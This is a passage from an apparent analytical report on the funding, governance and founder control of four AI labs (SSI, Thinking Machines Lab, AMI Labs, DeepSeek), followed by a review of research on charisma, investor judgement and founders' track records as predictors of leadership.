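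SSI raised its first $1 billion when it had about ten employees. Part of it came from a fund Gross ran with a partner, so at least one investor was not independent of the company. Early in 2025, investors led by Greenoaks Capital were putting in about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. That was six times its valuation the previous September. By then the company had about 20 people and had shown the public nothing. Sutskever was telling associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the methods used at OpenAI, and that it showed early promise.

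James Cham, a venture capitalist who had not invested, called SSI "super-high risk" but potentially world-changing. This is a common way to think about such a company. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in 2026. A 2% chance of matching that would be worth $30 billion, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares SSI would have to issue. An investor could therefore pay SSI's price while believing Sutskever would probably fail.

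Gross left at the end of June 2025 and soon joined Meta. CNBC had reported that Meta first tried to buy SSI and that Sutskever turned it down. Sutskever told staff and investors that Gross's time at the company had been winding down, that he himself was now formally chief executive, and that the technical team would continue to report to him. Levy became president. Investors had backed Sutskever, a famous scientist, alongside Gross, an experienced businessman, and a few months later Sutskever held both their jobs. SSI has not said whether the investors had any say in this.

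In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a stake in SSI after getting rare access to its secret research, as Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported from the announcement. Nvidia saw more than earlier investors had and employs people who can judge such work, so its decision is better evidence about the research than the earlier rounds were. But Nvidia also gained a customer, because SSI had until then used Google's chips and the deal gave it Nvidia's newest computers. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year.

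Neither Nvidia nor Safe Superintelligence (SSI) disclosed how much Nvidia invested. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* (2026) cited one source's estimate of several billion dollars, in addition to the more than $3 billion SSI had already raised. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. These estimates conflict, because $3 billion in earlier funding plus $5 billion from Nvidia would exceed $7 billion. Globes also reported in August that investors were pressing for signs of progress and that a first model might be close, but SSI had not confirmed this.

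### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati was born in Albania and went to Canada on a scholarship at 16. She trained as an engineer, worked at Tesla, joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its chief technology officer. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* credits her with leading the development of ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the coding system Codex. Large teams built all three, and other people made the main research advances behind them. Her record is therefore evidence that she could organise researchers and release products, but it is little evidence of her own technical achievement.

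Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation. Several former OpenAI researchers joined her, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. They had worked with her before and gave up good jobs to do so again, which is a stronger endorsement than an investor's. According to Maginative, some funds turned her down because her pitch contained no information about products or finances. Others, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, paid $2 billion for about a sixth of the company.

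Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, reported that the terms gave Murati a board vote equal to those of all the other directors combined, plus one, so on a board of five she would have five votes to the others' four. She would keep her majority if directors were added, because her vote would grow with the board. Delaware, where most large American start-ups are registered, lets a company's charter weight directors' votes this way. The report came out before the round closed, and the company has not published the final terms.

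Supervoting shares let a founder choose the directors, but those directors can still vote against the founder. A weighted board vote removes that risk. Nnamdi Okike of the investment firm 645 Ventures told Fortune (2025) that such a vote is rare because it "invalidates the core function of the board", leaving the other directors with no real part in decisions such as when to sell the company. Fortune added that the arrangement might not last, because investors in later rounds can demand ordinary terms if the company does badly.

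Murati might reasonably have wanted protection from a sudden dismissal like Altman's in 2023, though her own complaints had helped to bring that one about. If the reported terms are right, the directors of Thinking Machines could not act on similar complaints about her without her vote. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she argued that AI has too few structural checks. She may have meant the industry as a whole, but her own company seems to have fewer checks than most.

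In October 2025 the company released its first product, Tinker, which helps customers adapt other companies' models to their own tasks. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that month. In January 2026 three more co-founders, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup de inteligență artificială, fondat de o IT-istă născută în Albania* (2026). Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer, and gave his post to Soumith Chintala, who had helped create PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use.

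Two months later Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, and Thinking Machines agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new computers from 2027. According to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*, Nvidia's chief executive had put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion. Thinking Machines had raised a few billion at most, so its plans depended on Murati continuing to persuade investors.

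In July, Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, which it admitted was not the best available (Constantin 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). A smaller successor followed in November. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports the company's claim that the new model far outscored the earlier ones, and includes a fairly frank list of its faults. So the staff who remained after January could still build large models, though not yet leading ones.

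Investors seemed ready to pay more than three times the 2025 price for Thinking Machines. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited one person as saying the company would raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. The outlet soon raised the sum to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reported that by early November the figure was $5 billion and the venture firm Accel was leading the round, but the round had not closed and both firms declined to comment. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, wrote that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. The company has not confirmed that either.

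### AMI Labs

LeCun was one of the best-known scientists in AI when he left Meta in November 2025. In the 1980s and 1990s he had developed convolutional networks, the type of neural network that AlexNet later used, and banks adopted his system for reading handwritten cheques. He had spent twelve years at Meta, but had handed over daily management of its research laboratory in 2018. At his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, he became executive chairman and gave the chief executive's job to Alexandre LeBrun.

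LeCun explained this choice to the Financial Times in January 2026. He said he was good at inspiring people and guessing which technologies would work, but was too disorganised and, at 65, too old to be a chief executive. His self-criticism is weak evidence on its own, but it fits his conduct in 2018. He had also just criticised Meta for putting Alexandr Wang, who had no research experience, in charge of researchers. Both positions are consistent with the view that research and business careers prepare people for different jobs.

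LeBrun had the business experience. He had sold a speech-recognition start-up, Wit.ai, to Facebook in 2015, worked in LeCun's research group, and then co-founded Nabla, which makes AI tools for doctors. He kept his posts there as chairman and chief AI scientist, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026), and Nabla became one of AMI's first partners, with early access to its research. The partnership may benefit both companies, but LeBrun has an interest in each, so AMI's other directors would need to check the terms.

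AMI's founders had hoped to raise €500 million and got $1.03 billion, nearly twice as much. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observed that the company had no product or research result of its own, and attributed investors' enthusiasm to a name, an idea and some research demonstrations. AMI had about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. Its backers included Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's investment arm and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's personal investment firm.

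Unlike SSI's investors, AMI Labs' investors could read about the idea they were funding. LeCun wants to build "world models", AI systems that predict what will happen in their surroundings and use the predictions to plan. He published his design, JEPA, in 2022. A model that predicts every pixel of the next video frame wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves. JEPA first turns the scene into a compact description and makes its predictions only at that level.

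In December 2025 LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, which applies the idea to images and text. With 1.6 billion parameters, it did about as well on visual tasks as the best models with 2 billion, and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn its internal predictions into words. LeMagIT thought the accuracy unremarkable and the saving more interesting. VL-JEPA is evidence that the method works on a small scale, but it doesn't show that world models will replace language models.

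LeBrun warned investors that AMI was starting from fundamental research and could not release a product in three months or have revenue in six, as quoted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, which suggests that the label alone tells investors little.

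AMI has not published its control terms. The new investors paid $1.03 billion into a company valued at $3.5 billion before the investment, so they own about 23% of it, too little to outvote the other shareholders if votes follow ownership. LeCun's other work includes a professorship at New York University, and in August 2026 he joined a new fund that invests in early-stage AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). This would be a more serious distraction if he also ran AMI day to day.

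### DeepSeek

Liang began trading with two university classmates during the global financial crisis and later founded High-Flyer with them, a quantitative hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. High-Flyer had been buying AI chips for years and had about 10,000 from Nvidia before the United States restricted their export to China. In 2023 Liang turned High-Flyer's AI research unit into DeepSeek, and the fund provided much of its early support.

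Liang had no reputation in AI research, so he might have struggled to raise money as Sutskever did. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture capital firms wanted their money back quickly, which didn't suit a research laboratory. A year later he said that chip restrictions were a problem for DeepSeek but money never had been. No one outside his fund had to approve him as leader or could have stopped him if he was wrong for the job.

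He also ignored reputation when hiring. He told 36Kr that experience helps with short-term goals but that basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run. By his account, the team behind a 2024 model, V2, consisted of recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years into their careers, none of whom had returned from abroad. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the roughly 200 people named on DeepSeek's papers whose careers they could trace had studied and worked only in China.

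DeepSeek produced results before it took outside money. Its V3 and R1 models impressed American researchers early in 2025, partly because the company reported spending so little on training them. It released a larger model, V4, in April 2026. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so any investor could download a model and test it.

In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside round, worth about 50 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang contributed about 20 billion of that. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reported that most of the other investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages and agree not to sell for five years. They also got no voting rights, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln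 in debut funding round*, which notes that Reuters could not verify the terms.

A state-backed AI fund was the exception. It invested about $150 million directly, with voting rights and no ban on selling. At a valuation above $50 billion, that is less than 0.3% of the company, too small a stake to change anything by its votes alone. But the Chinese state hardly needs votes to influence a company. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to start.

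The second round, in November, raised an estimated 100 billion yuan. DeepSeek has disclosed nothing about it, but company registration records show who took part. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most, and mobile operators, carmakers and phone companies also invested, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

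The same records show what the round did to Liang's control. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum on which Chinese companies base shareholdings, rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) gives Liang's stake in June as 81.65%. If he bought nothing in November, his stake should have shrunk to

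81.65% × 16.447 / 19.919 = 67.42%

which is the figure that IT之家 gives for his stake now. So he led the first round with his own money but seems to have added practically none to the second.

Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles or merge it with another, so 67.42% is just enough. Liang probably controls about 85% of the votes. The 31 new outside investors hold their shares through another partnership, which owns about 17% of DeepSeek and is managed by a company 99% owned by Liang. He can vote those shares as well as his own unless the unpublished partnership agreement limits him.

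Outside funding has changed Liang's legal position very little, but it has given him investors to answer to. Some have pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint, and the company has been expanding the teams that build AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Before the June round, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. DeepSeek briefly suspended the second round after remarks about China's lag behind the United States, widely attributed to Liang, spread online.

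DeepSeek has not announced any change in how it hires. Its new valuation may help it keep staff whom richer companies want, since it puts a price on any shares they hold. It has already lost some, including Luo Fuli, who left for the phone maker Xiaomi. A bigger change may come with DeepSeek's planned 2027 share sale, because the company will first have to restructure, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Public investors may not accept the partnership terms, though Anthropic and SpaceX both sold shares that gave buyers very little say in the company.

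### What investors could know when they paid

DeepSeek's investors had the best evidence, because they could test its finished models and compare the models' prices with competitors' prices. AMI's investors could rely on published papers, which an expert could assess. Thinking Machines' first investors could ask Murati's former colleagues about her, but did not have a plan they could examine. Most of SSI's investors had to rely on Sutskever's career and what he told them in private.

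Before Thinking Machines had a product, its investors accepted a founder who could outvote the board. DeepSeek's investors accepted having no votes after the company had made several successful models. The founders' bargaining power explains these terms better than how much the investors knew about each company. Both rounds attracted more money than the founders needed from any single investor, so the founders could easily leave out anyone who objected to the terms.

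Many of the investors also had reasons to invest that were unrelated to the founder. Nvidia invested in SSI, Thinking Machines and AMI, and all three need the kind of chips it sells. Tencent wants to build AI into its apps, and CATL may want to sell equipment to data centres. Nvidia's backing is a particularly poor guide to whether a founder is right, because Nvidia can sell chips to founders who disagree with each other. Sutskever set up SSI on the belief that superintelligence could be dangerous unless its makers put safety first, whereas LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

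### What the departures show

Reputation was a good guide to whether these founders could attract money and people, but a worse guide to whether the people would stay. SSI's chief executive left a year after co-founding it, and four co-founders left Thinking Machines within a year of its first funding round. Of the four laboratories' founders, Murati was the only American whom investors had backed mainly for her management, and her laboratory has the most reported departures.

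The departures from Thinking Machines don't show that Murati manages badly. The people who left went to Meta and OpenAI, which were offering researchers very large sums. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Tulloch had turned down a Meta package that might have been worth as much as $1.5 billion, though Meta disputed that description. He left two months later. SSI has been so secretive that outsiders don't know how many of its other staff have left. But Anthropic faced the same offers and kept all seven of its founders, so pay can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's founders share control, while Murati reportedly controls Thinking Machines alone. That difference might help explain why Anthropic's founders stayed, but two companies are too few to tell.

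AMI is now the only one of the four whose famous founder is not also chief executive. SSI had the same arrangement until Gross left. If LeBrun manages poorly, AMI's directors can replace him and keep LeCun, whose reputation attracted the investors. At the other three, removing the chief executive would also mean removing the person investors had backed.

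## Charisma: what experiments and company data show

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati raised money before either had a product, and many of their investors had little to go on except what the founders told them and how they came across. Researchers have studied such judgements for decades and have good evidence that persuasive people get picked more often. It is harder to test whether they then lead better, and the evidence is mixed.

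Findings about charisma depend on how researchers define it. Max Weber thought it rested on followers' belief that a leader has extraordinary gifts, so many later researchers measured it by asking followers whether their leader inspired them. John Antonakis, who studies leadership at the University of Lausanne, and three colleagues objected to this in *Charisma: An Ill-Defined and Ill-Measured Gift* (2016). If a leader counts as charismatic because followers feel inspired, the claim that charismatic leaders inspire people is true by definition. They instead defined charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". This covers things a leader does, such as appealing to shared values, telling stories, using metaphors and showing feeling in voice and face, which an observer can count in a speech without knowing whether the speech worked.

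### What investors look for in founders

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 889 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016). Of these firms, 95% considered the people running a start-up an important factor in deciding whether to invest, and 47% considered them the most important. Another 37% put something about the business first, such as its product or market. Most investors also credited the team for their successes (96%) and blamed it for their failures (92%). The 2020 journal version more cautiously described the team as "somewhat more important" than the business.

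Investors can care about the team without caring about charisma. When the survey asked which qualities mattered in a team, investors mentioned ability most often, followed by industry experience. Californian investors, who are close to most American AI companies, rated passion nearly as highly as ability and gave less weight to experience. Almost half of all investors said they often made decisions on gut feeling, and 31% of those specialising in young companies did not forecast cash flows at all.

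The same investors also checked what founders told them. On average, a firm spent 118 hours investigating a company before investing and called ten references. The sample leaned towards successful investors, so others may be less careful. A survey also misses influences that investors don't notice or would rather not admit.

*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) reports an experiment on AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors and regularly emails investors about promising companies. Each email described the business and could also include the founders' background, the company's progress, such as its revenue or number of users, and the names of its existing investors. For 21 real start-ups, the researchers randomly hid some of this information, so different investors saw different details about the same company. They sent 16,981 emails to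 4,494 investors in the summer of 2013 and recorded who clicked to learn more.

Of the investors who opened an email, 16.5% clicked. Showing the founders' background raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. Information about progress or existing investors made no reliable difference on average, although people who had never invested responded to all three kinds of information.

The researchers also showed why hiding the information at random mattered. When they looked only at the emails AngelList would have sent anyway, the founders' background seemed to raise clicks by 4.6 points, about twice the effect found in the experiment. Good founders tend to have good ideas, so without the experiment, the researchers would have attributed some of the ideas' effect to the founders.

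Clicking is a much smaller step than investing, but investors who clicked were more likely to ask for an introduction and to invest. The founders' "background" in the emails meant a degree from a famous university or a job at a company like Google, so the experiment is evidence about credentials, not charm. In the 2017 journal version, Bernstein and colleagues disclosed that Kevin Laws was AngelList's chief operating officer and that the company had run the test to improve its emails. AngelList's involvement is a reason to repeat the experiment on another platform, but it would not have affected which investors saw which version.

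### Enthusiastic pitches

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, studied how founders deliver a pitch. They collected 1,139 videos that founders made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five American startup accelerators, including Y Combinator, which Sam Altman ran for about half of that time. A typical video lasted just over a minute. Each accelerator offered the same amount of money to every company it accepted in a given year, so the researchers could treat its decision as a yes or no.

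Hu and Ma used software to score the speakers' facial expressions ten times a second, along with their tone of voice and choice of words. They combined the scores into one measure of how positive, meaning warm, passionate and enthusiastic, each pitch was. To check the software, they had people compare pairs of videos. The people and the software agreed on which video was more positive 89.5% of the time.

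The accelerators funded 8.52% of the applicants. A pitch one standard deviation more positive than average (more positive than about five in six pitches, if they follow a bell curve) was 3 percentage points, or 35%, more likely to be funded. The accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Founders who talked more about their own ability did worse. These results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the founders' education and work experience.

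Among the start-ups that got money, those with more positive pitches later grew more slowly in staff and were less likely to raise more venture capital or survive. Hu and Ma think this is because the accelerators set a lower bar for warm founders and accepted dull ones only when the business looked excellent, so the dull founders who got in had better companies on average. They don't conclude that enthusiasm harms a company. Their explanation depends on assumptions about how good the two groups of applicants were to begin with. The companies were also too young for the study to count the rare huge successes on which venture capitalists make most of their money.

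To find out why investors prefer enthusiastic founders, Hu and Ma ran an experiment with 102 management students at Yale. Each student watched ten pitches, chose which companies to fund, and estimated each company's chance of survival. Their course credit depended partly on how well their choices had done. When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, students put the company's chance of survival about 2 percentage points higher, compared with an average estimate of 31%, but companies with more positive pitches actually survived less often. Hu and Ma calculated that mistaken beliefs like these explained 82% of the effect of delivery on students' choices, and that liking such pitches explained the other 18%. An investor who mainly enjoys an enthusiastic founder's company might notice and correct for it, but a mistaken belief that the founder is more likely to succeed is harder to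 correct for.

Enthusiasm can also backfire. National Mortgage Professional's *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm* describes research in which 1,811 people rated 182 videos from the fundraising website Kickstarter. According to Dong Liu, one of the researchers, viewers who thought a presenter was trying to shape their impression doubted the value of the proposal. This fits Hu and Ma's result if warmth helps only when it seems sincere.

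### Looks, voices and confident people

For *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (2014), Brooks, Huang and colleagues first studied 90 pitches at three American competitions where investors awarded prizes. Men's odds of success were 1.57 times women's. Attractiveness was associated with a 36% increase in success, but only for men. Real competitors differ in many ways besides sex and looks, so the researchers then ran two experiments that held the pitch constant.

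In one experiment, 521 adults watched videos for two companies and chose which to fund. The entrepreneurs weren't visible, and the researchers randomly chose which video had a man's voice and which had a woman's, keeping the scripts the same. Participants chose the company with the man's voice 68% of the time. In the other experiment, people saw a photograph of the supposed entrepreneur and rated how likely they were to invest, from 1 to 7. An attractive man scored 5.21 and a less attractive man 4.59. An attractive woman scored 4.14 and a less attractive woman 4.35, a difference that could be due to chance.

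The participants in these experiments were not professional investors, and the companies were all in veterinary technology. Brooks and colleagues also pointed out that investors who avoid women may not be acting irrationally. If later investors and customers will discriminate against a woman's company, an early investor may expect it to earn less. The preference is still unfair, and each investor's bias would give the next investor a reason to avoid women too.

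Hu and Ma also found that when only women pitched, the penalty for a less positive delivery was about nine times as large as for men. In mixed teams, the women's delivery had no measurable effect, though that part of the sample was small.

For *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff put students who did not know one another into groups of four. Group members and outside observers both rated dominant students, those who tend to be assertive and take charge, as more competent. In a second study, the groups solved maths problems from a business-school entrance test, so the researchers could check who was good at them. The dominant students weren't better at maths, but their groups thought they were, apparently because they offered more answers. For 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone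 suggested.

That study comes closest to explaining how a confident person without much expertise can end up leading experts. But its groups were strangers who worked together only briefly, and colleagues who see for months whether someone's answers are right should be harder to fool.

### Boards that look for a saviour

In *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002), the sociologist Rakesh Khurana argued that large companies were choosing chief executives for their charisma. He studied how more than 850 of the largest American companies hired and fired chief executives, and interviewed directors, executives and the consultants who search for candidates.

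Khurana traced the change to the 1980s, when large investment funds began to press boards to act if profits fell, and the business press began to treat chief executives as celebrities. A board in trouble wanted to show investors that it was acting, so it looked for an outsider whose name would impress them. Few people had such a name, and approaching them was risky because a leak could embarrass both sides. Directors therefore considered a short list of people who already held prominent jobs, and paid a great deal to hire one. They gave less thought to what the company needed, and often passed over insiders who knew the business.

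The new chief executive then faced enormous expectations and a board that had staked its reputation on the choice. Khurana thought this gave the newcomer too much power at first, and that the board would turn on them when they failed to meet those expectations. The next search began in the same way. Belief in a saviour also kept directors from looking for causes of failure that no single person could fix, such as a declining industry.

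One of Khurana's examples was Bank One, which hired Jamie Dimon in 2000 amid great excitement. JPMorgan Chase bought Bank One in 2004, and Dimon later ran the combined company and became one of the most admired bankers in the world. Khurana's complaint was about how boards choose, so one good outcome doesn't refute it. But the case shows that a celebrated outsider can be the right choice, and Khurana's interviews couldn't establish how often that happens.

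Data on candidates support part of his argument. Hu and Ma cite work by the economists Steven Kaplan and Morten Sorensen, who analysed professional assessments of candidates for executive jobs. They found that boards gave too much weight to interpersonal skills when hiring chief executives. Candidates with better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired, but the venture-backed companies they ran tended to do worse.

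### Charismatic chief executives and company results

Studies that compare chief executives often have a serious weakness because people rate a leader's charisma after they know how the company has done. Employees are likely to remember their boss's speeches as inspiring after three excellent years, but the same speeches might seem empty after three years of losses. A correlation between charismatic leaders and successful companies may therefore show only that success makes leaders look charismatic.

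For *Does CEO Charisma Matter?* (2006), Bradley Agle and three colleagues asked 770 senior managers at 128 large American companies to rate their chief executives' charisma. Managers gave higher ratings at companies that had done well in the past. The ratings did not predict how well the companies did afterwards, even though the managers worked directly with their chief executives and knew much more about them than an investor who hears a pitch.

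Agle's team also tested whether charisma matters most when nobody is sure what to do. David Waldman and colleagues had reported in 2001 that, among 48 large companies, those with charismatic chief executives had higher profits when managers thought their business environment was uncertain. Agle's team found no such pattern in its larger sample. The disagreement matters for AI because the leading companies can't predict what their own models will be able to do in two years, but two small studies of older industries can't settle it.

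In *CEO Charisma, Compensation, and Firm Performance* (2004), Henry Tosi and colleagues found that companies paid charismatic chief executives more. Charisma was also associated with a better share price in uncertain conditions, but not with higher profits relative to assets. Investors and boards may have responded to the leader's manner while the business did no better, or the share price may have reflected real prospects that did not yet appear in the accounts.

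Research on securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, makes the less flattering reading more likely. For *In Charisma We Trust* (2009), Tosi, Angelo Fanelli and Vilmos Misangyi coded how charismatic the language was in new chief executives' letters to shareholders, so they didn't depend on anyone's later memory of the person. Analysts gave more favourable recommendations to the companies whose leaders wrote more charismatic letters, and agreed with one another more. But their forecasts of those companies' earnings were less accurate, which suggests that the letters didn't convey useful information.

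A leader can also have too much charisma. Jasmine Vergauwe and colleagues, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Leader Charisma* (2018), measured the charisma of about 800 managers with a personality questionnaire covering traits such as boldness and showmanship. Some 7,500 of the managers' superiors, peers and subordinates rated how effective they were. Effectiveness rose with charisma up to a moderate level and then fell. The most charismatic managers did well on strategy and ambition but neglected the daily work of carrying plans out, while the least charismatic had the opposite problem.

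With the personality questionnaire, colleagues don't have to judge charisma and effectiveness at the same time. But effectiveness is still measured by colleagues' opinions, which depend on how the manager treats them as well as on results. The finding fits the common practice of pairing an outgoing chief executive with a deputy who runs operations, but the study didn't test whether such pairings work.

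### Experiments with speeches

Researchers can avoid the problem of hindsight by randomly choosing who hears a charismatic leader, before any results can influence people's opinions. Antonakis, Giovanna d'Adda, Roberto Weber and Christian Zehnder did this in *"Just Words? Just Speeches?"* (2022), hiring temporary workers to prepare letters for a hospital's fundraising campaign. Some workers heard a standard speech about the task, and others heard a speech with the same purpose that used more of the techniques in Antonakis's definition. Another group heard the standard speech and got extra pay for higher output.

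Workers who heard a charismatic speech produced about 17% more than those who heard a standard one. Extra pay had an effect of similar size, although a speech costs an employer almost nothing. The researchers measured output by counting finished letters, so the result didn't depend on anyone's rating of the speaker.

In follow-up laboratory experiments, people heard a speech and then played a game in which they could keep their money or contribute to a fund that benefited the group. More charismatic speeches raised contributions by up to 19%. The effect was much weaker in some social settings.

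This kind of charisma is also partly a skill. In the earlier study *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), Antonakis and two colleagues trained managers and business students to use the techniques. Other people then rated them about 0.6 of a standard deviation more charismatic on average. Leaders can therefore benefit from learning charisma, but this makes it less useful for choosing a leader, because a candidate may simply have had good coaching.

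These experiments are the best evidence that charisma causes people to work harder or cooperate more. But the speech was short and the workers had a simple job that the employer had already chosen, whereas a chief executive also has to decide what the job should be.

### What carries over to AI companies

Enthusiastic founders might do better in AI than they did in the accelerators, because persuading investors is part of running an AI laboratory. The start-ups in Hu and Ma's study received between $20,000 and $150,000 each, too little to make a weak company strong. A founder who raises billions can buy the computers and hire the researchers the plan needs, helping to make the investors' optimism come true. But Mustafa Suleyman raised more than $1.5 billion for Inflection and still could not find a way to pay for ever larger models.

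A well-known investor can also help a company recruit. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues randomly varied whether job seekers on AngelList's recruitment site saw that a top investor had backed a start-up. Those who saw this were 26% more likely to click on a job and 67% more likely to apply, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Track Record of Startups' Investors Draws Potential Workers*. News that a start-up had recently raised money made no difference. The effect of a top investor was stronger for younger companies, so a famous backer probably helps a new laboratory more than it would help OpenAI or Anthropic now.

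Unlike ordinary job seekers, many of the scientists AI companies compete for, like Murati's and Dario Amodei's first recruits, have already worked with the founders. They should have learned more from that than from a good speech. The studies of first impressions apply better to people who meet a founder briefly and cannot check the technical claims, such as some investors, officials and new directors.

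First impressions also matter less when people can test the product, as DeepSeek's investors could. Safe Superintelligence's early investors had no product to test, so their decision was the most exposed to the errors Hu and Ma describe.

The speech experiments probably apply to AI companies in one respect, since a leader who makes the work seem important may get more effort from the staff. Many researchers in these companies already believe they're working on the most important technology in history, so a speech may raise their effort less than it did for the people preparing letters. Extra effort also helps only if the leader has chosen the right direction. Sutskever and Yann LeCun have bet on different ideas of how to get beyond today's models, and an inspiring speech would make staff work harder on either one.

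Khurana's account fits only a few of these companies. Most AI chief executives founded their companies, so no board searched for them. The closest match is Mark Zuckerberg's choice of Alexandr Wang, a celebrated outsider whom Meta hired at great expense after a disappointing model. But the boards Khurana described wanted to impress shareholders who could punish them. Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes, and he had known Wang as a supplier for years. The belief that one person can save a company was more visible at OpenAI in 2023, when executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, who was not an outsider.

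Murati is the only woman among the ten people who run the companies covered in this report. Investors' preference for men's pitches might help explain this, but AI research also employs far more men than women, and several of these founders never had to pitch to strangers. Murati raised $2 billion without a product, so investors' preferences did not stop her, though nobody knows what terms a man with her record would have got.

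None of the studies measured whether charismatic leaders tell their boards the truth or judge risks well. The results on analysts and accelerators suggest that a persuasive manner made professionals more confident without making them more accurate. Directors who depend on a chief executive for their information might make the same mistake, but nobody has tested this on boards.

Mistakes about a founder may also be harder to correct in AI. Venture capitalists usually protect themselves by keeping the power to replace the people they back. In the survey, Gompers and colleagues found investors relatively unwilling to compromise on board control. They also cite earlier research in which only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public. Meta and SpaceX both went public with a founder in charge who held supervoting shares, and Murati reportedly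 has enough votes to overrule her whole board.

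## Track record and expertise: how well they predict good leadership

Past results should be a better guide than charisma to how well someone will lead, because founders can't rehearse them. Founders who have succeeded before are more likely to succeed than those who haven't, but most don't repeat their success, and the very biggest successes may be weaker evidence of ability than ordinary ones. Expertise looks like a better predictor, but the research comes from universities, hospitals and basketball teams, where the leader's job differs a lot from running an AI company.

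### Founders who have succeeded before

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that raised venture capital, nearly all of them between 1986 and 2000. It counts a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by December 2007. Only 708 of the founders had started more than one of these companies. The paper estimates each founder's chance of success after allowing for the year, the investors' experience, and the company's industry, location, age and stage of development.

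Founders whose previous company had succeeded had a 30.3% chance of succeeding with the next one. The chance was 21.8% for founders whose previous company had failed and 20.9% for first-time founders, and the difference between those two groups is too small to be reliable. So having started a company before made hardly any difference unless it had succeeded. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010) gives slightly different figures for the same study, 20% for founders who had failed and 18% for first-time founders, apparently from an earlier draft.

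These figures leave out founders who could not raise money again. Failed founders who did raise money again were probably better than the average failed founder, so the true gap between founders who had succeeded before and those who had failed may be wider.

Sam Altman's first company, Loopt, would have counted as a failure. The results were similar when sales for more than $50 million also counted as successes, but Loopt sold for less. Dario Amodei had not founded a company before Anthropic. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore both have been in the groups with lower odds of success. This is consistent with the findings, since about a fifth of the founders in those groups succeeded. But an investor who insisted on an earlier success would have missed both companies.

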